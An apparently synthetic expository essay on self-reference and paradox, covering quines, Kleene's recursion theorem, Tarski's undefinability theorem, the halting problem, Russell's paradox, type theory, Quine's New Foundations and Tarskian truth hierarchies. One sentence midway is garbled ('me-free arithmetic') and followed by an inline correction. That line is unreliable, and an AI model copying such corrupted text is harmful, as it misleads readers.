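# Levels of self-reference: how a system that models itself can avoid logical paradox

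## When does a system that refers to itself run into contradiction?

Self-reference occurs when a sentence, a program, a theory or a person refers to itself. Most of it is harmless, but some leads to contradiction. The standard example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then what it states is correct, so it is not true. But if it is not true, that is what it states, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes that historians often credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. In the twentieth century the same difficulty appeared in set theory, the theory of computation and the design of artificial reasoners. One old remedy sorts sentences, sets or acts of observation into levels and lets each level refer only to the levels below it.

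Whether a system needs such a remedy depends on how it uses its representation of itself. A self-modelling system holds such a representation and uses it in reasoning or action. *Self-reference and Logic* (Bolander, 2005) describes a small example, a robot that moves blocks around on a floor. Its model of the world is a list of formal sentences, such as one stating that the black box is on the floor. To reflect on its own beliefs, the robot needs further sentences, such as one stating that its list contains the sentence about the black box.

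Such a robot might use its self-model to describe itself (for instance, by writing out its own program), to evaluate its own statements as true or false, or to predict its own acts. Self-description is safe, and the contradictions come from evaluation and prediction.

### A program can contain its own description

A complete self-description looks impossible at first. A program that carried its whole text as a quotation would need a quotation inside the quotation, and so on without end. The way out is to carry part of the text, together with a rule for rebuilding the rest. Take this instruction:

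Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it writes down the instruction itself. The words outside the quotation marks are the command and the words inside are the material it works on. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, describes a program in the language Python on the same plan, with a template that has a slot for its own quotation. Two lines are enough:

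```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the template. The second line puts the quoted template into the slot marked %r and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The output matches the program character for character, and the program never opens its own file. Programmers call such a program a quine.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that covers quines and much else. Number all programs, and write run(e, x) for the output of program number e on input x. (Some programs never stop, so run(e, x) may be undefined.) Let f be any procedure that turns program numbers into program numbers and always finishes. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is a program number e for which

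run(e, x) = run(f(e), x) for every input x.

However f alters programs, some program behaves exactly like its altered version. The proof in Higuchi takes a few lines. For each x, let q(x) be the number of a program that, on input z, computes run(x, x) and, if this yields a number v, then computes run(v, z). Now let b be the number of a program that computes f(q(x)) from x, and set e = q(b). By the construction of q, run(e, z) equals run(run(b, b), z). Since run(b, b) is f(q(b)), which is f(e), programs e and f(e) behave the same, though their text may differ. For example, if f adds 1 to every number, then two neighbouring programs somewhere in the list do the same thing, even though no number equals its own successor.

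*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives the reading of the theorem that is useful for an agent. A programmer writes a blueprint, a program with two inputs, one for data and one for "my own code". The theorem then supplies a finished program that behaves like the blueprint with the finished program's own code as the second input. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives both a self-printing program and a self-recognising one, which prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. A program with an interpreter can also run its own code on other inputs. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) uses this to implement ordinary recursion, with a program that adds the results of running itself on two smaller numbers.

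So an agent can have access to its entire program without contradiction. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) says that conventional mathematics deals with the paradoxes by banning self-reference. That seems backwards as an account of computability theory, since Kleene's theorem guarantees self-reference in every general-purpose programming language. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes e as a program that "knows" its own source code. The quotation marks are needed because the theorem guarantees a program access to its full source code, but not a way to work out what that code will do.

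### Truth about one's own sentences

Evaluation needs a language in which sentences can be about sentences. The sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that they can also be about sentences if each formula is coded as a number. He gave every symbol a number and used a fixed rule to combine the numbers of a formula's symbols into one large number, the formula's code, from which anyone can recover the formula. The code of a sentence φ is written ⌜φ⌝. With this coding, a property of sentences becomes a property of numbers, and arithmetic can express many of these.

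One operation on codes matters more than the rest. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the sentence that results from writing the number m into the blank of formula number n. This is a mechanical computation, so arithmetic can define it and prove its individual results. From it comes the diagonal lemma: for every property A that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence G such that arithmetic proves

G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

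Let B(v) be the formula "the number sub(v, v) has property A", and let e be its code. Let G be B(e), the formula with its own code written into its blank. G is then the sentence "the number sub(e, e) has property A". By definition, sub(e, e) is the code of the sentence produced by writing e into formula number e. Formula number e is B(v), so that sentence is G. Hence G holds exactly when G's own code has property A. Like the quine, this construction applies a template to its own quotation. Gaifman (2004) traces the whole family to Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891, followed by Gödel's proof in 1931, Rudolf Carnap's first statement of the lemma in 1934 and Kleene's theorem in 1938.

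Strictly, G refers only to a number and does not contain the phrase "this sentence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G is not strictly self-referential but behaves mathematically as if it were. This behavior is enough to cause problems, so a rule against words like "this" or "I" would not prevent them.

Now add truth. Alfred Tarski, in a paper of 1935, required any adequate theory of truth to yield, for every sentence φ,

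True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

This is the T-schema, and True is a truth predicate, a predicate that applies to the names of sentences and is meant to hold of exactly the true ones. An instance reads: "The black box is on the floor" is true if and only if the black box is on the floor. It is hard to imagine a more innocent principle, and Bolander points out that the schema is consistent when it stands alone. Tarski's theorem concerns what happens in company. Any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains the T-schema for all its own sentences is inconsistent. The proof is the liar:

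1. λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), by the diagonal lemma, with "is not true" as the property A.
2. λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝), by the T-schema for the sentence λ.
3. True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the theory is useless. But as Higuchi remarks, the theorem does not rule out a truth predicate that covers only a restricted language, or one that belongs to a stronger metalanguage (a language used to talk about another language, called the object language).

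The robot's beliefs can be treated as a formal theory, with "I believe that φ" taking the place of "True" in the schema. Bolander argues that if the robot takes its introspection to be correct, its theory contains "I believe that φ if and only if φ" for every φ, which has the same form as the T-schema. The theory might be consistent at first and become inconsistent later, when the robot learns an ordinary fact about its surroundings that, together with the schema, lets it form a liar sentence. Bolander concludes that an introspective agent cannot consistently acquire and keep the belief that its introspection is correct.

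That seems to me-free arithmetic a little too quick.

*Correction: the garbled line just above should read "That conclusion is a little too quick."*

Read from right to left, the schema commits the robot to believing every truth. That is a claim to omniscience, which goes well beyond trust in introspection. Dropping this half of the schema does not by itself prevent contradiction, because the knower paradox derives one from weaker principles about knowledge.

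### The contrary agent

The same argument works with acts in place of sentences. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, left or right. Let P be a predictor, a program that takes the code of any such agent and always answers "left" or "right". We can build an agent that obtains its own code, as the recursion theorem allows, runs P on that code, and presses the button that P did not predict. P is therefore wrong about this agent. The construction doesn't depend on how P works, so no predictor that the agent can consult is always right.

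*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) constructs an agent of this sort, who falsifies any prediction about herself, and concludes that in general no algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. This rules out an algorithm that predicts every agent, but not one that predicts this particular agent. A second predictor can do so by running P on the agent's code and giving the opposite answer, though it will fail in turn on a new agent that consults it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes a similar point with two people. Self-referential arguments cannot stop Alice from predicting Bob, and she needs only a bit more computing power than he has. She may be unable to tell Bob her prediction without spoiling it, but she can show him afterwards that she had it. The contrary agent's act is therefore as determined as any other, but the agent cannot get a reliable forecast of it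 in time to defy it.

By the halting theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program e and input x, whether e stops on x. Suppose such a program H existed. We could then write a program that takes a number n and uses H to check whether program n stops on input n. The new program loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". Let p be the new program's number. On input p, it stops exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H cannot exist. *Undecidability everywhere?* presents the same proof using an agent that calls a subroutine named PREDICT on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. Writers usually credit the theorem to Alan Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects examples of this attribution, which its title calls into doubt.

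The theorem also applies to questions that look much easier. Higuchi considers a test for whether a program returns zero on every input. Given any program e and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, simulates e on x, and returns zero once the simulation ends. The new program always returns zero if and only if e stops on x, so a reliable test for "always returns zero" would also decide halting. Although an agent can read its own code and count the letters in it, it has no general method for deciding what code does.

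### What the contradiction needs

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, follows the mathematician F. William Lawvere in reducing these arguments to one calculation. Imagine a table in which f(s, t) is the verdict of item t on item s. Go down the diagonal, where each item passes a verdict on itself, and change every entry by a rule α that leaves no value as it was. This gives a new series of verdicts, g(t) = α(f(t, t)). If some item u in the table already delivered those verdicts, then at u itself

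f(u, u) = g(u) = α(f(u, u)),

and α would leave a value unchanged, contrary to assumption. With membership as the verdict and sets as the items, this is Russell's paradox of the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The contradiction has three ingredients:

| | Liar | Contrary agent | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to name oneself | diagonal lemma | recursion theorem | program receives its own number |
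| A faithful evaluation | T-schema | predictor that is always right | halting test that is always right |
| A reversal | "is not true" | press the other button | loop if the test answers "stops", otherwise stop |

*Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* traces the naming to the fact that a function's name can be among the things the function applies to. For example, codes of formulas are numbers, and programs can take program texts as input. But a direct loop isn't necessary, since Yablo's paradox uses an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue.

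Self-reference without a reversal does not lead to contradiction. An example is the truth-teller, the sentence "This sentence is true." Formally, it is a sentence τ with τ ↔ True(⌜τ⌝), an equivalence the T-schema already yields for every sentence. We can call τ either true or false without contradiction, but nothing determines which it is. Similarly, if an agent presses whichever button the predictor names, either prediction comes out right.

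The reversal need not contain the word "not". Curry's sentence is "If this sentence is true, then F", where F can be anything, say that Santa Claus exists. Call the sentence C:

1. C ↔ (True(⌜C⌝) → F), by the diagonal lemma.
2. True(⌜C⌝) ↔ C, by the T-schema.
3. True(⌜C⌝) → (True(⌜C⌝) → F), from lines 1 and 2.
4. True(⌜C⌝) → F, from line 3, which uses the same assumption twice.
5. C, from lines 1 and 4.
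6. True(⌜C⌝), from lines 2 and 5.
7. F, from lines 4 and 6.

Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then F", can be used to prove any claim F, including that Santa Claus exists. Bolander holds that self-reference leads to paradox only if it involves negation "or something equivalent". Curry's sentence fits the second phrase because, when F is false, it amounts to a denial of its own truth. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Curry's argument assumes less about logic than the liar paradox does, so someone who blocks the liar by changing only the rules for "not" still faces Curry's paradox. Yanofsky presents a close relative, Löb's paradox, and finds it puzzling. His version relies on a device that turns the code of a sentence back into the sentence inside a formula. This device is a faithful evaluation, which Tarski's theorem already rules out.

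A third value, for sentences that are neither true nor false, can prevent the contradiction because ordinary negation can leave "neither" unchanged, and the contradiction requires a reversal that changes every value. Similarly, a program that consults a predictor that never answers will wait forever, so no prediction is false. Yanofsky shows that the contradiction returns with a strengthened liar, a sentence that declares itself false or meaningless. Its reversal turns true into false and both other values into true, so it changes every value. A program cannot carry out the matching reversal, because it would have to detect that another program will never stop. A language that can state that a sentence lacks a truth value can express the reversal, so it is not protected from the contradiction.

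A system can also avoid contradiction by using a weaker evaluation, "provable" instead of "true". The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence G that is equivalent to the statement that G is not provable. This is not contradictory, because a theory need not prove every truth. As Higuchi sets out, a consistent theory does not prove G, and if it also proves no false claims that a computation of some kind exists, it does not prove the negation of G. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. His second, which takes further work to prove, states that a consistent theory cannot prove the arithmetic sentence that expresses its own consistency, provided the theory contains enough arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

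## How does sorting sets into types block Russell's paradox?

Early set theory assumed that every condition determines a set, namely the set of all things that meet the condition. Logicians call this assumption unrestricted comprehension. In symbols, for every formula φ(x),

∃A ∀x (x ∈ A ↔ φ(x)),

where x ∈ A means that x is a member of A. In 1901 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell tried the condition "x is not a member of itself". Comprehension supplies a set R for it, and the contradiction takes two lines:

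1. x ∈ R ↔ x ∉ x, for every x, by comprehension.
2. R ∈ R ↔ R ∉ R, by taking R for x.

Comprehension plays the role of faithful evaluation in this paradox. It guarantees that membership in R matches the condition that defines R, much as the T-schema guarantees that "true" matches the facts. Russell reported the problem in 1902 to Gottlob Frege, whose system of logic contained it.

In 1908, Ernst Zermelo and Bertrand Russell each published a way to block the paradox. Zermelo kept the language of set theory but weakened comprehension, so that a condition can only pick out members of a given set. Russell changed the language so that "x ∉ x" was no longer a formula.

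### Simple types

The type theory in most textbooks is simpler than Russell's own. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine’s set*, traces it to Tarski, around 1930, and remarks that uninformed accounts of Russell's theory often describe this later one. Every variable has a type, which is a whole number, and the grammar has two rules:

- "x = y" is a formula only if x and y have the same type.
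- "x ∈ y" is a formula only if the type of y is exactly one higher than the type of x.

Type 0 holds individuals, which can be anything. Type 1 holds sets of individuals, type 2 holds sets of those sets, and so on. Comprehension still applies to every formula the grammar permits, but the grammar permits "x ∈ y" only when y is exactly one type higher than x. No type is one higher than itself, so "x ∈ x" and "x ∉ x" are not formulas. The theory therefore cannot express whether a set belongs to itself, and comprehension cannot form Russell's set of all sets that don't belong to themselves.

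The theory is consistent, at least if ordinary set theory is. With two individuals, type 1 has four sets, type 2 has sixteen, type 3 has 65,536, and so on. These types satisfy all the theory's rules, so the rules cannot lead to a contradiction. But if there are finitely many individuals, every type is finite, so arithmetic requires an additional axiom that there are infinitely many individuals.

### Ramified types and the vicious circle

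Russell's own theory, developed with Alfred North Whitehead in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), was stricter because he blamed the paradox on a kind of circular definition. His vicious-circle principle holds that if one can define a thing only by referring to the whole of a collection, that thing cannot belong to the collection.

An example from *Principia* is the claim that Napoleon had all the qualities of a great general. Having all those qualities sounds like one more quality of a great general. By the vicious-circle principle it cannot be one of them, since its definition refers to all of them. Russell therefore split each type into orders. A property whose definition refers to no totality of properties has the lowest order, and a property whose definition refers to all properties of one order belongs to the next order up. This is the ramified theory of types. It deals with the liar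 too, because a statement about all statements of order n has order n + 1 and so is not about itself. (Tarski later divided languages in a similar way.)

Many definitions in ordinary mathematics break the principle. For example, a real number can be treated as the set of all rational numbers below it. If a set S of real numbers has an upper bound, its least upper bound is then the set of rationals that belong to at least one member of S. This definition refers to real numbers in general, so in the ramified theory the least upper bound has a higher order than the numbers it bounds, but in calculus it must be a real number of the same kind. Mathematical induction has the same problem, because a natural number is supposed to have *every* property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next, and no statement in the ramified theory can refer to every property at once.

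To solve this problem, Russell assumed the axiom of reducibility: for every property, of whatever order, some property of the lowest order applies to exactly the same things. The least upper bound then has a lowest-order equivalent, so the calculus proofs that depend on it still work. But the axiom reintroduces by assumption most of what the orders had ruled out, and Russell could give little justification for it except that mathematics needed it. In the second edition of *Principia* (1927), he tried to do without the axiom and found that he could no longer derive parts of the theory of real numbers and of well-ordered sets.

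The ramified theory is quite weak without the axiom of reducibility. In *Overview of Randall Holmes's Home Page*, Holmes finds that this axiom amounts to the axiom of union in a simple typed theory of sets. The axiom of union states that the members of the members of a set form a set. The least upper bound discussed earlier is a union of this kind.

In the 1920s Leon Chwistek and Frank Ramsey saw that giving up the vicious-circle principle eliminates the orders and leaves only simple types. Ramsey argued that many circular descriptions are harmless. For example, "the tallest man in the room" identifies a man by referring to a group that includes him, but it does not bring him into existence. Simple types are enough to exclude Russell's paradox without the orders.

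### Levels on descriptions only

Simple types have their own drawback, which is repetition. There is an empty set in every type from 1 upwards. If the number 3 is the set of all three-membered sets, as Frege proposed, there is a separate number 3 in every type from 2 upwards. The theory proves the same things about each copy, because raising every type in a proof by one gives another proof. Both Holmes and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine’s New Foundations* compare this repetition to a hall of mirrors.

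In 1937 the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed to treat all the copies as one. His theory has a single kind of variable, one empty set and one number 3. It is known as New Foundations, or NF, after the title of his paper. Types survive only in a test that decides which conditions comprehension covers:

1. Write out the condition using only variables, ∈, = and logical words such as "not", "and" and "for all".
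2. Look for a way to give each variable a whole number, the same number wherever the variable occurs.
3. For every part of the form "x ∈ y", the number of y must be one higher than the number of x. For every part of the form "x = y", the numbers must be equal.

If some assignment meets all the requirements, the condition is stratified, and NF has an axiom that the corresponding set exists. (Logic programmers use a related test on rules that contain negation.) Here are four conditions, with n(x) for the number given to x:

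| Condition | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ∉ x | n(x) = n(x) + 1 | fails |
| x = x | n(x) = n(x) | passes |
| there is no y with x ∈ y and y ∈ x | n(y) = n(x) + 1 and n(x) = n(y) + 1 | fails |
| for all z: z ∈ y ↔ for all w (w ∈ z → w ∈ x) | n(z) = n(w) + 1, n(x) = n(w) + 1, n(y) = n(z) + 1 | passes with w = 0, z = x = 1, y = 2 |

The third condition leads to a variant of Russell's paradox. A set of all things that meet it produces a contradiction, just as R does, and the test rules it out even though no variable appears on both sides of the same ∈. The fourth condition expresses that y is the power set of x, the set of all subsets of x.

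The trivial formula "x = x" has a surprising consequence here. Everything is identical to itself, so the corresponding set V contains everything, including itself (V ∈ V). Zermelo's theory rules out such a set.

NF avoids Russell's paradox because it does not let us pick out from V the set of things that are not members of themselves. That step needs Zermelo's principle that any condition picks out a subset of a given set. NF has this principle only for stratified conditions, and "is not a member of itself" is not stratified.

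What a failed test means needs some care. It means that comprehension does not supply the set under that description, and the set may still exist. Take the set that consists of x and all the members of x. Its members are the things z with z ∈ x or z = x, and this condition fails, since n(x) would have to be both n(z) + 1 and n(z). But "z ∈ x or z = y" passes, for any x and y. So the set exists for any x and y, and nothing prevents us from choosing y to be x. We get the same object by a different description. (For the Russell set R no other description helps, because pure logic shows that there is no such set.)

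According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ZF, the standard descendant of Zermelo's theory, bans circularity from the *constitution* of sets, while NF bans it only from their *description*. In ZF, there can be no endless chain in which each set has the next as a member, so no set is a member of itself. Levels can therefore apply to things or only to the ways we specify them, and only the second choice allows self-membership. A collection can then include itself, as V does, as long as no set may be defined by the general condition that its members include themselves.

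This freedom means that Cantor's theorem, which says that every set X has more subsets than members, cannot hold for every set in NF. Every subset of V is also a member of V, so V cannot have more subsets than members. Cantor's proof supposes that a function f pairs each member x of X with a subset f(x), then collects the members with x ∉ f(x). In NF, a function pairs things with the same number, but a subset of X must have a number one higher than a member of X. The condition x ∉ f(x) is therefore unstratified, so the proof cannot use it to form the set it needs.

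A related theorem can still be proved in NF, namely that the one-member sets {x}, for x in X, are fewer than the subsets of X. When X is V, the set of everything, it follows that there are fewer one-member sets than things, even though each thing x seems to have exactly one {x}. Both can hold only if the pairing of x with {x} is not a set in NF when x ranges over everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this behaviour can plausibly be regarded as "the paradoxes bubbling up again". That seems fair, but a strange theorem is a much less serious problem than a contradiction.

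### Is New Foundations consistent?

Quine's test blocks the known paradoxes, but that does not prove that NF is free of other contradictions. The tower of types can't be used to prove this either, because NF treats levels that differ in the tower as the same. In the example above, "there are exactly two things of this type" is true at type 0 and false at type 1.

Confidence in NF fell in 1953, when Ernst Specker proved that it contradicts the axiom of choice, which states that if a set is divided into non-empty parts, some set contains exactly one member of each part. Forster (2025) explains in *Quine's Set Theory NF* that simple type theory is compatible with choice, so the consistency of NF could not follow from it in any simple way. In 1962 Specker published the more encouraging result that NF is consistent if and only if simple type theory stays consistent when one adds the axiom φ ↔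 φ⁺ for every sentence φ, where φ⁺ is φ with all types raised by one.

Ronald Jensen proved in 1969 that a slightly weaker theory, NFU, is consistent. NFU permits urelements, objects that have no members and yet differ from the empty set. The proof, as Holmes sketches it, runs as follows:

1. Take the stages of the ordinary set-theoretic universe, each of which contains all subsets of the stages before it. Choose any increasing sequence of stages and let them serve as types 0, 1, 2 and so on.
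2. If the sequence skips stages, a type contains more objects than there are sets of objects from the type below. Treat the surplus objects as urelements.
3. Pick finitely many sentences. Which of them are true depends on the stages chosen. Ramsey's theorem, a result about finding uniform patterns in large collections, supplies a sequence for which the choice makes no difference: every selection of enough stages from it makes the same sentences true.
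4. In that sequence, moving up one type changes no truth value, so φ ↔ φ⁺ holds for each of the chosen sentences.
5. A contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, so all of them together are consistent. Specker's theorem, which also holds with urelements, carries the result over to NFU.

NFU also has a universal set, and with axioms of infinity and choice it supports classical mathematics outside set theory. Holmes thinks the consistency of NF itself has no bearing on the philosophical questions about Quine's approach, since NFU answers them equally well. This is right for self-membership, because it has been clear since 1969 that levels on descriptions are enough to block the paradox, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

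Proving NF itself consistent took much longer, because step 2 needs urelements to hold the surplus and NF has none. In 1995 Holmes proposed a substitute called tangled type theory. In this theory, a set of type 5, for example, has members of types 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and its members of any one of those types are enough to identify it. Holmes showed that the theory is consistent if and only if NF is, but found it so weird that he gave up any belief about whether NF is consistent.

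From 2010 Holmes claimed to have a proof that NF is consistent. Forster's timeline dates the proof to that year, but Holmes now says that early versions certainly contained errors, and few people could check them. In *The consistency of NF in Lean*, a February 2022 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Timothy Chow said he had asked Holmes about using Lean to settle the lingering doubts. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Sky Wilshaw completed the verification in 2024. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw, 2024) describes the result as consistency relative to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice.

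Lean checked only the hard part of the proof, the construction of a model of tangled type theory, according to *New Foundations is consistent*, the project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir. The step from there to NF was on paper, and in March 2026 Holmes still described formalising it as a plan. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean, though Holmes reports having checked this by hand.

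Publication has lagged. Forster cites the twenty-second posted version of the paper, *NF is Consistent* (2015). A copy of Holmes's home page from May 2025 lists the submission as still in preparation, and the March 2026 talk mentions no journal. Still, there is little reason to doubt the result. The remaining step is a variant of Jensen's argument, which specialists have known for decades.

### The type of all types

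The logic of the proof assistant Lean also has to avoid paradox. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has type Nat, the type of natural numbers, and Nat has type Type. In a 1971 theory, the logician Per Martin-Löf gave Type itself the type Type, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from this.

Russell's argument does not carry over directly, because "x has type A" is not a statement that one can negate within such a theory. Girard's paradox takes a longer route, through orderings. An ordering is well-founded if no chain in it goes down for ever. In outline:

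1. Let W be the type of all well-founded orderings. Each element of W is a type together with a well-founded ordering of its elements. Since Type belongs to Type, W is a type like any other.
2. Call ordering A smaller than ordering B if A fits, with its order intact, below some element of B. Orderings cannot go on getting smaller for ever, because an endless series would mark out an endless descent inside the first of them. So "smaller than" is a well-founded ordering of W. Call this ordering Ω. It is itself an element of W.
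3. Every ordering A in W is smaller than Ω. To see this, match each element a of A with the part of A below a. All these parts are smaller than A, so A fits into Ω below the element A.
4. Since Ω is in W, Ω is smaller than Ω. Repeating Ω without end gives a chain that goes down for ever, which contradicts step 2.

A proof assistant with this flaw would accept a proof of anything. The standard remedy is to replace Type by a series of universes, Type 0, Type 1, Type 2 and so on, each of which belongs to the next. A type whose definition ranges over all of Type 0 goes into Type 1 or higher. The W built from types in Type 0 is then in Type 1, so Ω is not one of its own elements and step 2 fails. (Haskell, a programming language, keeps Type in Type. Its programs can run for ever anyway, and nobody relies on it to certify mathematics.)

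Lean and the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, make one exception to this rule. A proposition that refers to all propositions is itself a proposition. This violates the vicious-circle principle, but logicians have found no contradiction in it. If the same exception applied to Type 0, however, Girard's paradox would return.

Universe levels bring back the hall of mirrors. A function that returns its input unchanged needs a type to work on. If it accepts only types in Type 0, it cannot take Type 0 itself as an input, and one needs a second copy for Type 1, then a third. Lists, pairs and every theorem about them multiply in the same way. The usual answer is level polymorphism, in which a definition contains a variable for the level:

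```
def same.{u} (α : Type u) (x : α) : α := x
#check same.{1} ((α : Type) → α → α) same.{0}
```

The first line defines the function once for every level u. The second applies it to itself, and Lean accepts this because the outer copy works at level 1 and the inner copy at level 0.

Rocq users can usually write Type without a level number. The program gives each occurrence its own level variable, collects the requirements (this level must be below that one), and rejects the definition if no assignment of levels satisfies them all. This procedure closely resembles Quine's test, except that Rocq's types actually have the levels it finds, whereas Quine discards the numbers once a condition has passed.

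A level variable in Lean stands for one level at a time, though, and a single proposition cannot state that something holds for every level. Agda, another proof assistant, allows functions that take a level as input, but the type of such a function can lie above all the finite levels, in an extra universe that Agda adds for the purpose. Simple type theory has the same limitation as Lean. Holmes points out that its axiom of infinity is meant to hold for every type, but the language cannot quantify over types, so the axiom is actually an endless list of axioms, one for each type.

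## How does Tarski's hierarchy let a system speak of truth, and how high can it go?

No consistent theory of arithmetic can contain the T-schema for all its own sentences, so Tarski put the truth predicate for one language into another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, his paper, first published in Polish in 1933, defines truth in a metalanguage. The metalanguage contains a copy of the object language, names for that language's sentences and the predicate "true". It has no truth predicate for its own sentences, but a third language can supply one, a fourth can do the same for the third, and so on.

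### One sentence on three levels

Take the robot that moves blocks around on a floor. Let L₀ be a language about boxes and numbers, with no truth predicate. (It needs the numbers to code sentences.) L₁ adds the predicate True₁, which applies to sentences of L₀. L₂ adds True₂, which applies to sentences of L₀ and L₁. An ordinary sentence then climbs as follows:

- L₀: The black box is on the floor.
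- L₁: "The black box is on the floor" is true₁.
- L₂: "'The black box is on the floor' is true₁" is true₂.

By the T-schema for each predicate, either all three sentences hold or none does. The higher levels are therefore of little use for a single sentence that one could repeat, but they are useful for generalisations. With True₁, the robot can state that every L₀ sentence on its list is true₁, even if the list is endless.

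Now try to write the liar with the level-1 predicate. The diagonal lemma works in L₁ as it does in arithmetic, so there is a sentence λ₁ with

λ₁ ↔ ¬True₁(⌜λ₁⌝).

1. λ₁ contains the predicate True₁, so it belongs to L₁ and not to L₀.
2. True₁ holds only of sentences of L₀. Hence ¬True₁(⌜λ₁⌝).
3. By the equivalence above, λ₁ holds.
4. The T-schema for True₂ covers L₁. Hence True₂(⌜λ₁⌝).

The old contradiction does not arise, because the T-schema for True₁ does not cover λ₁. In effect λ₁ is the sentence "This sentence is not a true sentence of L₀", which is as harmless as "This sentence is not a true sentence of French". L₂ has its own liar, λ₂, which is true₃, and so on up the hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the liar cannot be formed in Tarski's hierarchy. That is correct for a sentence that denies its own truth at every level, but a sentence that denies its own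 truth₁ can be formed, and it is true₂.

Tarski wanted to define truth rather than assume a predicate for it. This is easy for "F and G", which is true if and only if both F and G are true. It is harder for "for all x, G", because G contains the variable x and so is neither true nor false on its own. Tarski therefore started with satisfaction, a relation between a formula and an assignment of objects to its variables. An assignment satisfies "for all x, G" if it satisfies G no matter how we change the object assigned to x. A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it.

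These clauses explain satisfaction of a long formula in terms of satisfaction of its parts. To turn them into one definition, the metalanguage has to be able to express that there is a relation that obeys all the clauses and connects the given assignment with the given formula. This requires set theory or a higher-order logic, which gives the metalanguage its extra strength.

Set theory has no obvious stronger language above it, and mathematicians usually define truth for it informally, in English. But Azriel Levy found partial definitions of truth within set theory. He sorted sentences by logical complexity into classes Σ₁, Σ₂, Σ₃ and so on, and for each n he gave a formula that holds of exactly the true Σₙ sentences. The negation of a Σₙ formula need not be Σₙ, so the liar sentence for Σₙ truth falls outside the class the formula covers. One language can therefore contain a truth predicate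 for each class of its own sentences, but not one for all the classes together.

### Two ways to add a truth predicate

One can add True to a theory as a new symbol and write axioms for it instead of defining it. Let S be any first-order theory that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, including induction. The obvious axioms for True are the T-schema for S, which has one axiom for each sentence in the language of S.

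This achieves almost nothing. As Weaver (2022), in *Hierarchies of Tarskian Truth Predicates*, points out, the larger theory proves no new sentence of the old language. The reason is that a proof can use only finitely many instances of the schema, say those for φ₁, ..., φₖ. Throughout the proof, we can replace True(x) by

(x = ⌜φ₁⌝ and φ₁) or ... or (x = ⌜φₖ⌝ and φₖ).

The proof still works, and it no longer mentions truth. For a similar reason, the theory cannot prove that whenever two sentences are true, their conjunction is true. It can prove this for any particular pair, but the general claim covers infinitely many pairs.

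Weaver's theory Tarski(S) has general axioms. To the axioms of S it adds:

- Every axiom of S is true.
- If a rule of inference leads from true sentences to a sentence C, then C is true.
- "For all n, A(n)" is true if and only if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true.
- The T-schema holds for every sentence in the language of S.
- Induction holds for every formula, including those that contain True.

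Tarski(S) proves that S is consistent, and the proof is short:

1. A sentence with a one-step proof in S is an axiom, so it is true.
2. Suppose that every sentence with a proof of at most n steps is true. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every sentence with a proof of n + 1 steps is true as well.
3. By induction, every theorem of S is true.
4. By the T-schema, "0 = 1" is not true. So S does not prove it, and S is consistent.

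Step 3 applies induction to the formula "every sentence with a proof of at most n steps is true". This formula contains True, so the induction axioms of S do not cover it, and the proof needs the larger set of induction axioms in Tarski(S). If S is consistent and Gödel's second theorem applies to it, S cannot prove its own consistency. The language of S can express this consistency as a statement about numbers that code proofs, so Tarski(S) proves a sentence in that language that S cannot.

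A shorter list of axioms is enough when S is PA. The theory CT, for "compositional truth", which Hayashi and Leigh (2025), in *Tarskian Theories of Krivine's Classical Realisability*, set out, has full induction and three axioms about truth:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- "If A then B" is true if and only if the truth of A implies the truth of B.
- "For all x, A(x)" is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n.

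The T-schema is now a theorem, because every arithmetic sentence is built from equations in finitely many steps. It is also a theorem that the induction axioms of PA are true, which we prove by applying induction once to the formula "A(n) is true", where the variable A ranges over all formulas.

Does someone who accepts S have to accept Tarski(S)? Weaver argues that this requires no prior idea of truth, only a willingness to reason with infinitely long sentences. List all the sentences of S as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and define True by the endless conjunction

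(True(⌜A₁⌝) ↔ A₁) and (True(⌜A₂⌝) ↔ A₂) and ...

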